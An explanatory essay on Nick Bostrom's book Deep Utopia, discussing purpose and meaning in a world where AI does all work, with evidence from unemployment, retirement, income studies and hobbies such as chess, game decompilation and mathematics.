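# Meaning and purpose in a solved world: Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia and the debate over life after superintelligence

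## What Deep Utopia asks and the terms it uses

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a book about what people would live for if artificial intelligence (AI) could do everything better than they can. Bostrom supposes that people build machines far more intelligent than themselves, do so safely, govern the result well and make good use of the wealth that follows. Human labour then becomes obsolete, as does human effort for any other practical purpose. The challenge that remains, he writes, is "not technological but philosophical and spiritual". Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, calls this challenge an "existentialist threat", a play on "existential threat", the subject that made Bostrom famous.

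Bostrom was born in Sweden and studied philosophy, mathematics, physics and computational neuroscience. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he received a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000, lectured at Yale for two years and then moved to Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005. He is known for his work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) and for the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. The institute closed in April 2024, a few weeks after *Deep Utopia* came out. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports that Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy" and recalls the 2023 controversy over a racist email he sent in the 1990s. Bostrom now runs a nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

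Bostrom's previous book, *Superintelligence* (2014), was about what happens if AI development goes wrong. He warned that a machine much more intelligent than people would be hard to control and could wipe out humanity. In *Deep Utopia* he considers what happens if AI development goes well.

### The basic terms

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science, social skills and general wisdom. The definition does not depend on what the intellect is made of. Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are not integrated enough to count as intellects. Bostrom points out, for example, that you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific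 community.

In the same paper he listed technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly, since it would do research better than people can. They include ways to end ageing and disease, copy human minds onto computers, and finely control human mood, emotion and motivation. The last of these matters a great deal in *Deep Utopia*, published twenty-one years later.

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation's control over nature is close to the maximum possible. Writers on the book differ about how far off that is. Arena Magazine invites readers to fast-forward 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years, while Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, allows anything from years to millennia. Bostrom leans towards the early end, saying in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview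 with Spencer Greenberg, that it might arrive "perhaps not long after the machine intelligence transition, if things go well". Intuitions about how long technologies usually take to develop are not much of a guide if a superintelligence does the research.

A solved world is one whose practical problems technology has already solved, or could solve without human effort. Bostrom calls the human situation in such a world post-instrumental, meaning that nobody's effort is needed for any practical purpose. People in a solved world may still want things they can't have. For example, two billionaires may each want the largest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth will satisfy both. But neither could get closer to the goal by working, because AI would do any job better and more cheaply.

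A plastic world is one in which people can reshape everything at will, including human nature. Bostrom treats this as a separate concept, and it seems possible for machines to meet a community's every need while its people keep the temperaments they were born with and still get bored or envious in the ordinary way. In a plastic world, people could also choose their temperaments.

A solved world does not strictly require AI. When Greenberg asked whether humanity could reach utopia without superintelligence, Bostrom said that in principle it could get most or almost all of the way. Given unlimited time, programmers could write separate software for each task in the economy, though building one AI that learns all the tasks would be much easier. The philosophical problem therefore arises in a solved world however it comes about.

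### The ladder of utopias

Bostrom sorts utopias by how much of the human predicament they remove. In *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith sets out five levels, each more radical than the last.

1. A governance and cultural utopia is a society with better institutions or better values, on feminist, Marxist or some other lines. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, gives the example of a place where people still fall ill and die but everyone has good health care for free.
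2. In a post-scarcity utopia there is plenty of everything, though people may still have to work to put it to use. The medieval Land of Cockaigne, which Cuthbertson describes as having walls made of sausages and a sky that rained cheese, is the classic fantasy of plenty.
3. In a post-work utopia nobody has to sell their labour. Some might carry on working for the status it brings, since status stays scarce: only so many people can go to Oxford or Harvard, in Smith's example.
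4. In a post-instrumental utopia the chores and errands of private life go too. Bill Gates does not need a job today, Smith observes, but he still has to brush his teeth. At this level his teeth would be clean before he noticed that they needed cleaning.
5. In a plastic utopia people can also change themselves. Arena Magazine describes them altering their bodies, emotions and desires by taking a pill, or merely by thinking.

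The rungs overlap somewhat. The peasants who dreamed of Cockaigne wanted to rest as well as to eat, which puts their dream partly on the third rung. Some of what the ladder describes already exists. Bostrom remarks that people with full refrigerators and free weekends have much of what those peasants longed for, and that hardly anyone now regards this as utopia.

Most utopian writing describes the lower rungs. Alexander reports that Bostrom calls such utopias "shallow" because their inhabitants still have problems but handle them better. Someone without a job on the third rung can still have ordinary reasons to train for a race or learn a language. The "deep" in the title refers to the fourth rung, where most of those reasons disappear.

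Bostrom told Greenberg that each small step in the climb looks like an improvement. The present world without childhood leukaemia, for example, is better than the present world. But if you keep adding improvements, at some point the result stops being attractive, and he compares this to a face after too much plastic surgery. He thinks this helps explain why most people can list several dystopias but would struggle to name one utopia. Even one person, considering only their own tastes, finds it hard to describe a future they would really want.

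### What Bostrom sets aside

Bostrom considers several problems on the way to a solved world more pressing than the one he writes about, and he named three of them to Greenberg. The first is alignment, which he sees as a technical problem that needs clever people who are good at mathematics and computer science. The second is governance, which he describes as a broader political challenge with no clever solution. People could use perfectly aligned AI for war or oppression, so keeping most of the uses good takes continuous effort by many people. The third is the ethics of digital minds. Some AI systems may be conscious, or have other attributes that give them moral status, and somebody has to work out which ones do and then make sure people treat them properly.

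*Deep Utopia* "just brackets all of that", Bostrom said, to reach the question "What then?" He thinks somebody should probably ask it at some point, even though most of our time should go into making sure that we get there at all. So he stipulates the book's happy outcome rather than forecasting it. When Cuthbertson asked him whether the world was heading for utopia or dystopia, he answered, "We're moving towards both, rapidly."

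Deep Utopia also gives little attention to the benefit of ending suffering. A solved world would presumably be rid of most of the misery that now afflicts people and animals, and Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that this alone would possibly be reason enough to want it. The book concentrates on which positive values could exist once the bad things have gone. This is a reasonable way to isolate a philosophical problem, but it means that the discussion of purpose covers only part of the case for or against such a future. A reader could conclude that life in a solved world would lack something important and still think it far better than the life most people have had so far. Bostrom says that he is not trying to sell utopia. He is optimistic in the end about how good life there could be, but he also thinks it might require us to give up or deeply rethink some of our present values.

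### Why ask the question now

Bostrom thinks of philosophy as having a deadline. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he explains that in his late teens it occurred to him that superintelligent AIs, or humans with enhanced minds, would eventually make present philosophical work obsolete. He decided to concentrate on questions where it might matter to have the answer now rather than in a few hundred years. The meaning of life in utopia seems like a question to leave for later, since the utopians will have better philosophers and plenty of time.

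He gives two reasons for not waiting. The first, which Hammerton quotes from the opening pages, is that "our civilization looks to be approaching a critical juncture" at which people will make consequential choices about the kind of future they want. If superintelligence goes well, somebody will have to decide what to do with it, and Bostrom would rather they did not rely on the first idea that occurred to them. He told Greenberg that the book's "secret purpose" is to give people something to read before they deliberate, whether they do so in an AI laboratory, in a government or in a process that includes all of humanity. This is compatible with the deadline idea because, although a superintelligence might be an excellent adviser, people would still have to decide what to ask it for.

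The strength of this reason depends on how near the juncture is, and by late 2026 informed people think it is quite close. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both think the world needs a plan that makes sense. Others besides Bostrom now ask what the plan should be for. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay published by Google DeepMind's institute, argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia.

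Bostrom's other reason would hold even if superintelligence never arrived. He suggests that deep utopia can serve as a "philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions allow us "to study the elementary constituents of our values" by separating goods that normally come together. Someone who runs every morning gets fit, and the running itself may also be good, but in ordinary life it's hard to tell how much of the value comes from each. If a pill supplied all the fitness, whether running still seemed worth doing would show whether it had some value of its own or was mostly a means to an end. Arena Magazine reports that, in Bostrom's analysis, many of the activities people now regard as intrinsically valuable have a large instrumental component.

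This is a good use for a thought experiment, but it only works if we can judge the extreme case, and Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that we can. He told Greenberg that our goals depend on where we are now, so imagining a very different life can feel like contemplating somebody else's. He also said that it is hard to form an opinion on such matters that reflects more than one's upbringing and personality. Unlike physicists' detectors, which are built for the energies under study, human intuitions about a good life were formed under scarcity, and it's not obvious how well they work outside it.

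Hammerton thinks both reasons are excellent but complains that Bostrom never returns to them. He suspects that without reminders of why the topic matters, many readers will finish the book unconvinced that it deserved so much attention.

### The form of the book

That complaint is partly about the way Bostrom chose to write. *Deep Utopia* is roughly 500 pages long and takes the form of a story. An older version of Bostrom lectures for a week, with a chapter for each day, and three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, attend, argue about what they have heard and go to the baths afterwards. Students interrupt with objections, the lights fail and a fire alarm goes off. The auditorium is named after the tobacco company Philip Morris, later after Exxon and then after Enron. Detailed side arguments appear as lecture handouts. The assigned reading is chiefly the letters of Feodor the Fox, who wants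 to improve the world but isn't sure how, and a tale about a space heater that inherits a fortune. The book has no conventional conclusion, and a dean cuts the final lecture short.

Bostrom worked on the book for six years and told Kirkus Reviews that it "kind of forced itself to be written". According to the Kirkus profile, the nested structure let him distance himself somewhat from his ideas and approach them from several sides. He told Greenberg that he designed the book as an experience rather than as an argument for a thesis. He wanted it to put readers in a generous and playful frame of mind, because he suspects that people's answers about the future depend on the attitude they bring to the question.

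Hammerton mostly enjoyed the result, though he grants that detractors will call the book bloated and say it could be a third of the length. He calls it "a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment" and finds the missing conclusion especially jarring. Alexander thinks the story barely disguises a dense philosophy book. He still calls including it a good, if weird, decision, because it is hard to get anyone to read that much philosophy. But it bothers him that none of the fiction takes place in utopia. He argues that if nobody can write a convincing story about people living happy and meaningful lives there, that counts against the vision, and he is not sure he could write one himself.

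Bostrom has a partial answer. He told Kirkus Reviews that the three friends, who spend their days going to lectures and talking about big ideas at a hot spring, live much as he might hope people would live once nobody needed a job. He suggested that their days are almost "a fragment of utopia". But their life only illustrates the third rung, because they still have to sit through the lectures to learn what is in them.

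## Life when AI does all paid work

Nobody has a job on the third rung of Bostrom's ladder, a condition he calls shallow redundancy. Chace explains in a review on his website that machines do everything people now do for money, and do it cheaper, better and faster. The redundancy is shallow because people still have private reasons for doing things. According to Hammerton, Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as "relatively superficial" and spends most of the book on what comes after it. But job loss is the part of his scenario that we can best check against experience, because many people already live without paid work.

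### Why wanting more would not keep people in work

People who doubt that machines could cause mass unemployment often argue that human wants have no limit, so somebody will always have to make the things people want. The argument has held so far. When machines took over most farm work, food became cheap, and people spent what they saved on things that still required human labor. The children of farm workers found jobs making those things.

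Shallow redundancy begins when no such things are left. Suppose you want a second house, and a team of robots will build it for a tenth of what human builders charge. Your wish creates work only for robots. If you look for a job to pay for the house, any employer could instead use a machine that does the work better for less. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the result could be "something approximating full unemployment" if AI succeeds.

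Economists have a more careful version of the objection, based on comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, there may not be enough of them to do everything, so it can still make sense to leave some tasks to people, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist. This is correct, but it only shows that people could find work at some wage, which may be too low to live on. If a machine can do a day's typing for fifty cents, no typist can charge much more than that. A review of *Deep Utopia* on the Bayesian Investor blog says that hiring people loses its appeal when robots understand the task better, work faster and cost less than it takes to feed a human worker.

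According to the same review, Bostrom finds it unclear whether automating most human labour, but not all of it, would raise or lower wages. People who do the remaining tasks might be in great demand, or they might have to compete with everybody who has lost a job elsewhere. So mass unemployment might come long after machines have taken over most of the tasks that make up today's jobs.

A few jobs might survive even full automation because customers care who does them. Chace reports two of Bostrom's suggestions, that some customers may want a conscious practitioner and that some jobs may need a person with moral status. A grieving client, for example, might want a counsellor who can feel grief. Neither requirement would protect human workers if conscious machines arrived. A preference for human beings as such might last longer. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*,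 an article about the book, notes that interest in chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. People like to watch other people compete, but a few players can entertain millions of spectators, so this kind of work could not employ a whole population.

If things go well, income from capital and land could provide luxury for all even after wages end, according to the Bayesian Investor review. That would depend on who owns the capital and land. Someone who owns nothing and can't sell their labour has to live on what other people decide to give them, which is one reason Bostrom's assumption of good governance matters so much.

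### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a slump, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) considered a future with little work. He predicted that by about 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. He assumed that capital would grow at 2% a year, multiplying about seven and a half times in a century, and that technical efficiency would grow at more than 1% a year. If there were no important wars and no important increase in population, he thought humanity might solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or at least come within sight of doing so. He considered unemployment caused by machines "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

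In Keynes's essay, the 15-hour week is closer to a prescription than a forecast, although both The Economist and Cuthbertson present it as his forecast of how much people would work. Keynes thought "the old Adam" in us would be so strong for ages to come that everybody would need some work to be contented. He therefore proposed sharing the remaining work as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, and thought three hours a day would satisfy most people. This remedy would not work in Bostrom's solved world, where no useful work remains to share.

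Bostrom told Cuthbertson that productivity has risen enormously, as Keynes predicted. Working hours have fallen much less than Keynes hoped. The Economist reports that the average working week in the rich world has dropped from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40 today. Bostrom puts the decline at roughly 25%. He also counts longer education, parental leave, sick leave and retirement, which don't show up in the length of a normal working week. Even so, he says that "greed has triumphed over sloth", meaning that most of the productivity gains went into consumption.

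Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we satisfy only by rising above our neighbours. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and admitted that the relative ones might be insatiable, but he does not seem to have expected relative needs to keep so many people working. Relative needs only partly explain why people still work so much. Bostrom acknowledges that people have also spent their extra income on things that make life better in absolute terms.

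### Goods that stay scarce

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more or better than other people. One example is the largest yacht in the world, which Bostrom's two billionaires both want. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add 20 metres to get back in front, and this contest can use up any amount of wealth. In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch argued that as people get richer, positional goods make up more of what they want. People spend more time competing for these goods, and the goods' prices and share of the economy rise. The Economist thinks this pattern could continue in an AI utopia.

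The Economist adds that land would also stay scarce. Settling other planets might hugely increase the space for building but would not make it infinite. If humanity had powerful AI but never became spacefaring, housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it does in rich countries today. For these reasons, The Economist considers the term "post-scarcity" slightly misleading.

Scarcity of this kind would change how people get scarce things, though it would not bring jobs back. Someone born poor today can sometimes work their way into a better neighbourhood. If nobody can earn anything, the house by the sea goes to whoever already owned it, or to whoever the rules favour, and a person without capital can do very little about it. This seems a more serious problem than the rivalry of billionaires. According to The Economist, Bostrom observes that some competition is a failure of coordination,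 and that people who agreed to stop competing would have time for better things. The yacht owners could agree to halve the length of both boats and keep the same ranking, but that would not help people who start with no boat.

### A culture of leisure

Bostrom thinks society should respond to the loss of jobs by developing a leisure culture. Hammerton quotes him describing hobbies, spirituality, art, sport, nature, food and conversation as "playgrounds for our souls", where people would express their creativity, learn about one another and develop their virtues. Bostrom told Cuthbertson that this needs a culture that "emphasises enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and efficiency", and that society would first have to overhaul the school curriculum. Children now spend much of their time at school preparing to be useful to employers, and would instead need to learn how to enjoy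 a free day.

Keynes also hoped that people in a richer age would honour those who can take direct enjoyment in things. He complained that "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", and he mocked the "purposive" man, who cares so much about the remote results of everything he does that he loves only his cat's kittens' kittens.

Some past and present groups may offer precedents for life without paid work. Hammerton says that Bostrom includes interesting historical case studies, and the Bayesian Investor review mentions two precedents from the book, retirement and the end of child labour. We don't regard a pensioner or a nine-year-old without a job as a failure, and someone living in 1800 might have struggled to imagine how much leisure both would one day have. The Economist suggests aristocrats and bohemians, who enjoy the arts, as examples, along with monastics, athletes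 and the retired.

Keynes called the idle rich an "advance guard" who were spying out the promised land for everyone else. He judged that most of them, people with an independent income but no associations, duties or ties, had "failed disastrously". He also feared a general "nervous breakdown" of the kind he saw among the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and clean but could find nothing more amusing to do.

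Some other precedents are also weaker than they look. Monks and athletes chose their way of life, and most follow a strict timetable. Aristocrats' social rank depended on most other people having to work. Pensioners and children are better examples because they include nearly everyone of a certain age, although pensioners usually have a career to look back on and children have school. Many people today would not expect a leisure culture to be enough. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites an American poll in which 67% of respondents agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

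### What unemployment does to people

The best-known study of a community without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had shut. According to *The Marienthal Study*, by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, the fieldwork ran from November 1931 to May 1932 and the book came out in 1933. Marie Jahoda wrote the main text. Lazarsfeld, the project's director, wrote in a preliminary report, *An unemployed village* (1932), that all but eighty of the 1,500 inhabitants were out of work. The Archives put unemployment lower, at about half the workers, with three-quarters of families affected.

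The researchers collected an unusual amount of detail. Migrant Knowledge (2020), a history blog, lists records on 478 families, meal records for 40 families, life histories of 62 people and time sheets for 80 people. Lazarsfeld did not want his ten psychologists to seem like reporters, so they made themselves useful by handing out clothes and running classes. Later, they agreed to continue the popular sewing class only if the women promised to provide household accounts.

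They found that free time had done the villagers little good. Loans from the free library fell by half. People stopped reading newspapers even when they were free, and left political organisations that no longer charged a subscription. The psychologist Oscar Oeser adds in a 1939 summary that 88 out of 100 men carried no watch. Children's Christmas wish lists came to 1.5 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for children from nearby villages with less unemployment.

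These results sound very bad for a leisure culture, but the villagers were also desperately poor. They lived on an average of one schilling a day, and half of their suppers consisted of coffee and a little bread. Lazarsfeld sorted the inhabitants by attitude and found that morale followed income. The 14% he called unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month, the 47% he called resigned had 30, and the 39% he called broken had 23. Poverty doesn't obviously explain why people stopped borrowing free books, but hunger and worry could have left them with little desire to read. Because the village lost its work and its income together, we can't tell from the study what would have happened if the income had stayed.

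Jahoda later argued, as Chan and colleagues describe, that a job provides five things besides money: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a share in a collective purpose. Another psychologist, Fryer, replied that unemployment harms people mainly through lack of money, which leaves them unable to plan or act. Creed and Macintyre compared the two theories in a survey of unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity were not significant. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't establish causes, but it suggests that both theories are partly right.

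Marienthal has since hosted a more controlled experiment. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated a programme that guaranteed a job to residents who had been out of work for at least nine months. It ran from October 2020 to March 2024, with 62 people in the first group. The researchers paired similar participants and chose at random which of each pair would start four months earlier. Those already in work had more income and security than those still waiting, and reported more structure in their days, more social contact, a stronger sense of collective purpose and more recognition. The gains largely lasted in later years. But the programme provided a wage and an occupation together, so the results don't show how much the occupation contributed. Most participants also did projects for their municipality, and in a solved world they would know that a machine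 would do those projects better.

### Why retirement is different

Retired people mostly don't suffer from not working, which suggests that lack of work isn't bad in itself. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which about 70% of retirees showed little change in wellbeing, about 25% dipped and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved. The study only included people who survived for roughly eight years after retiring, which may make the results look better than they are. Retirement also causes a decline in cognitive abilities and is associated with a small drop in the sense of purpose, although people leaving exhausting jobs with little autonomy often gain purpose.

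The most useful comparison is between unemployment and retirement in the same person. In a German study, people who were unemployed until they reached retirement age became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found 23% less depression once people passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant rise in government payments or social activities. Chan and colleagues infer that being able-bodied and jobless lowers people's well-being until they reach an age when society accepts not working. This fits another finding in their review, that unemployed people have the same average mood from day to day as employed people but are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

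This helps Bostrom's case. Much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from lost income and standing, and people might lose neither in a world of shared abundance. Few people would be embarrassed to be jobless if nobody had a job. A British study in the same review found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, household or neighbours are also unemployed. But morale still collapsed in Marienthal, where most families were unemployed, so sharing unemployment with others is not enough to protect people who are poor. The people most at risk may be those who lose their jobs early, while most of their neighbours still work and attitudes to unemployment haven't changed.

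The evidence on retirement also partly supports the leisure culture. Volunteering can improve older people's life satisfaction and sense of purpose, and benefits appear at as little as one hour a week. People may therefore need less work to be content than the fifteen hours a week Keynes suggested. But volunteers usually do something that other people need, and they benefit more when they feel appreciated. It is unclear whether they would benefit as much from a task that a machine could do better.

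### What people do with free money

Lottery winners are almost the reverse of the villagers in Marienthal, since they receive money without losing their jobs. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working. In 2026 dollars, the average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. The Americans who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was already psychologically rewarding.

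So most people who come into money don't want to stop working. But they make this choice in a society where work brings respect and their colleagues still need them. We can't assume that the same people would miss work in a society where nobody had a job. These figures also don't show whether the winners who quit were happier afterwards.

A large American experiment tested smaller, regular payments. The nonprofit OpenResearch enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020, a random third of them received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, a rise of about 40% in household income, while the rest received $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised September 2025), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that the larger payments reduced the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points, working time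 by one to two hours a week, and income other than the transfers by about $1,800 a year.

The recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, a finding particularly relevant to Bostrom, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in exercise, childcare or self-improvement. Recipients took more interest in starting a business, but the number who did so didn't rise significantly. Their wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the control group. OpenResearch acknowledges that cash alone can't deal with chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of housing.

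The cash trial is a weak test of life without work. Most recipients still needed a job, they knew the payments would end, and an hour or two a week is little time to develop a new way of living. The first year also overlapped with the pandemic. Still, the results give no reason to think that people will take up painting or philosophy just because they get money and a little free time. Bostrom's proposal does not depend on that, because he also wants to change education and culture, which neither the lottery studies nor the cash trial tested.

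### Choice and dependence

Chan and colleagues find that people without jobs do much better if they chose to stop working, a condition that shared abundance might not satisfy. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced out, and their wellbeing declines much as it does for the unemployed. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked out of financial need and would rather have been at home. In a fully automated economy, people who want paid work would have no way to get it. A generation that grew up in a world without jobs might not mind this, but people who have already built their lives around a career probably would mind a great deal.

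A further worry is that people would depend on whoever provides their income. The Gulf states come fairly close to the situation Bostrom describes, since oil revenue allowed their governments to support much of the population. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs offered security, good wages and light workloads, and Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private ones. After the oil price fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities, and when the public objected, the authorities often responded with repression. Citizens who live on income from machines could end up in the same position if they have no say in how the owners or the state share it out.

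## Life when AI makes hobbies, learning and care unnecessary too

People who live comfortably without a job can still get fit, learn Italian, do up the kitchen or look after a grandchild, for reasons that have nothing to do with wages. Bostrom's leisure culture relies on such reasons. Most of them disappear in what he calls deep redundancy, because machines can also provide the fitness, language skills, renovation and childcare, and do it better than people could. Smith puts the difficulty as "Why do anything at all?" Bostrom therefore thinks lost jobs are the smaller problem, since people without jobs can turn to private projects unless those are unnecessary too.

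### Shopping, exercise, learning and parenting

To see how much would be lost, we can separate the result people want from an activity from the doing of it.

Shopping is the easiest case. Someone shops for a lamp because they want one that suits the room. A machine that could predict their taste well enough could choose the lamp they would like most and deliver it before they thought of looking. They could still enjoy an afternoon browsing the shops with a friend, but they would know that they'd have liked the machine's choice better than whatever they brought home. Bostrom thinks that gardening and collecting antiques could come to feel pointless too. A machine could deliver a complete antiques collection without the collector having to search for any of it.

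Hammerton reports that Bostrom imagines nanobots, or microscopic robots, conditioning our bodies while we sleep, so that going to the gym would no longer make anyone fitter. Advanced technology could presumably also supply the other benefits people exercise for, such as a better mood or greater perseverance. In principle, a machine could produce any change in you that exercise produces, but it could not make it true that you ran up a hill yourself. Much of the dispute about deep redundancy is over whether that fact has any value once it makes no difference to your body or mind.

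Learning would become unnecessary if AI could edit knowledge and skills directly into the brain. According to Hammerton, Bostrom analyses this prospect in a five-page handout. You could go to bed with no Italian and wake up fluent. You would skip the verb tables and awkward conversations, but you would also never have the evening when a page of a novel first made sense. Many students would accept that trade. Installed skills would also make other activities possible, since somebody who woke up able to play the piano could spend the day playing it. So people who study in order to do something else might not lose much. People who enjoy working things out would lose more, because they would wake up already knowing the answers.

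Parenting is a harder case because it affects someone else. Parents want a happy, healthy and well-brought-up child, and Bostrom suggests that robots could be better at raising one. A man who lifts weights when he could take a pill harms nobody, but if he insists on looking after his daughter when a robot would do it with more skill and patience, he may be making her worse off in order to feel useful. Still, a robot can't simply take over their relationship. The daughter may want her own father even if he is less patient, and then his company is part of what is good for her. But it is hard to know what children would want if excellent machines had helped to raise them. Bostrom also points out that raising children would fill only a small part of a very long life.

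Friends face a similar problem. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg mentioned a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but he said this was not true of all her friends. Bostrom replied that if AI became better company than people, we would lose one of the ways we are useful to one another. We might still want to see our friends, even though they would no longer need our company.

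### The argument that purpose would disappear

Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which "holds the squishy bits together and gives it shape". Everyone who has ever lived has needed to do things, from earning the rent to brushing their teeth, and these needs have given their lives structure. He wonders what would happen to our souls without that structure, and whether we would "just become contented pleasure blobs".

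The exoskeleton comparison is about losing structure as well as goals. The unemployed villagers of Marienthal still urgently needed to get enough to eat, but their days had lost their structure. The comparison also suggests a solution. Many animals have internal skeletons, and people without practical needs might similarly be able to structure their lives through commitments of their own.

The worry about purpose can take the form of an argument with two premises:

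1. **The effort premise:** a person has purpose only if they have a worthwhile aim that calls for their own effort.
2. **The shortcut premise:** in a solved world, every worthwhile aim has a shortcut, meaning that a machine can achieve it without the person's effort.
3. **Conclusion:** in a solved world, nobody has purpose.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, since an aim with a shortcut doesn't require anyone's effort. The effort premise is close to how Bostrom described purpose to Greenberg, as something worthwhile that you have to work at for some time and that draws on your different abilities. But the shortcut premise is stronger than his claim, which was only that shortcuts would exist for "a very wide range" of aims. A single exception would make the premise false, although it would take many to fill a life.

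Most replies deny the shortcut premise. A golfer aims to get the ball into the hole with a club, so dropping it in by hand wouldn't achieve the aim. Promises and traditions can also require a particular person to act. If you promise to visit your aunt, sending a robot doesn't keep the promise. Other critics deny the premise because they doubt that any civilisation could solve all its practical problems.

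Someone could instead deny the effort premise and say that loving and appreciating good things gives a person enough purpose, even if they achieve nothing. Bostrom makes a similar suggestion about meaning. Someone could also accept the whole argument but deny that its conclusion is so bad. A life full of pleasure and beauty might be very good without purpose, and people who could redesign their own minds need not feel that anything was missing.

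### Chess after Deep Blue

We can already test part of this argument, because machines have overtaken people at a few valued activities, most famously chess. Ordinary phones can now play it better than any grandmaster, yet The Economist noted that interest in the game has grown since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. This suggests that people play chess for reasons other than finding the best moves.

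Chess was well placed to survive the arrival of stronger machines because people don't play it to make something others need. A club player wants to beat another club player, and a machine that could beat them both doesn't stop either from winning. Each new game also starts with the result open, however many games the machines have played. Machines even made practice easier, because a player with no partner could play against one and then find out where they went wrong.

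The growth of chess is good evidence that people can keep caring about an activity for decades after machines become much better at it. It doesn't prove that computers did the game no harm. The internet made it much easier to find an opponent, and we don't know how popular chess would be if people were still the best at it.

### The end of decomp.dev

Other activities have fared worse. For years, hobbyists have decompiled video games, which means working backwards from the finished program to recreate its source code. A game of moderate size could take a group of volunteers several years. The website decomp.dev, which opened in 2024, tracked their projects. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* explains that the site displayed progress bars to motivate contributors.

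The site announced on October 15, 2026 that it was closing. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) quotes the site's pseudonymous administrator, Encounter. Encounter wrote that watching the progress go up had been fun "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort". Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do much of the work quickly, with some human guidance. Encounter said the progress bars had become part of "a hollow numbers game", played by people who just wanted to "make number go up".

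This seems to support the purpose argument. The number on the bar measured the same thing as before, but it was no longer evidence that somebody had worked hard. However, Encounter complained at least as much about how people behaved. Some took unfinished projects, completed their own copies with AI and contributed little or nothing to the originals. Others rushed out barely working versions of games while the volunteers were still decompiling them. Nobody could keep track any longer of which projects were mainly human work. Encounter concluded that AI had broken "the community aspect" of the hobby.

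How AI affects hobbyists depends on what they want from the hobby. According to Koebler, some people decompile games to run them on new machines, modify them, preserve them or look for glitches that help them finish faster. These people want the code, and AI gives them more of it. Others do it for the challenge. They can still decompile a game by hand, just as a chess player can ignore chess engines, but a stranger with an AI subscription may finish the same game first, and teammates who want to work by hand are harder to find. Only the site's public index closed, so the hobby may survive in smaller groups. This is mostly one administrator's account, and hobbyists who were glad to get the code might describe the events differently.

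### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is a more serious case, since people devote their working lives to it. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. For 2026 she counts 13, all solved with AI, including the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years.

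Some mathematicians describe something close to deep redundancy within their own subject. In September, OpenAI's models solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Afterwards, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He still had chores to do, such as unloading the dishwasher, but if he proved another theorem, it would be for enjoyment or edification.

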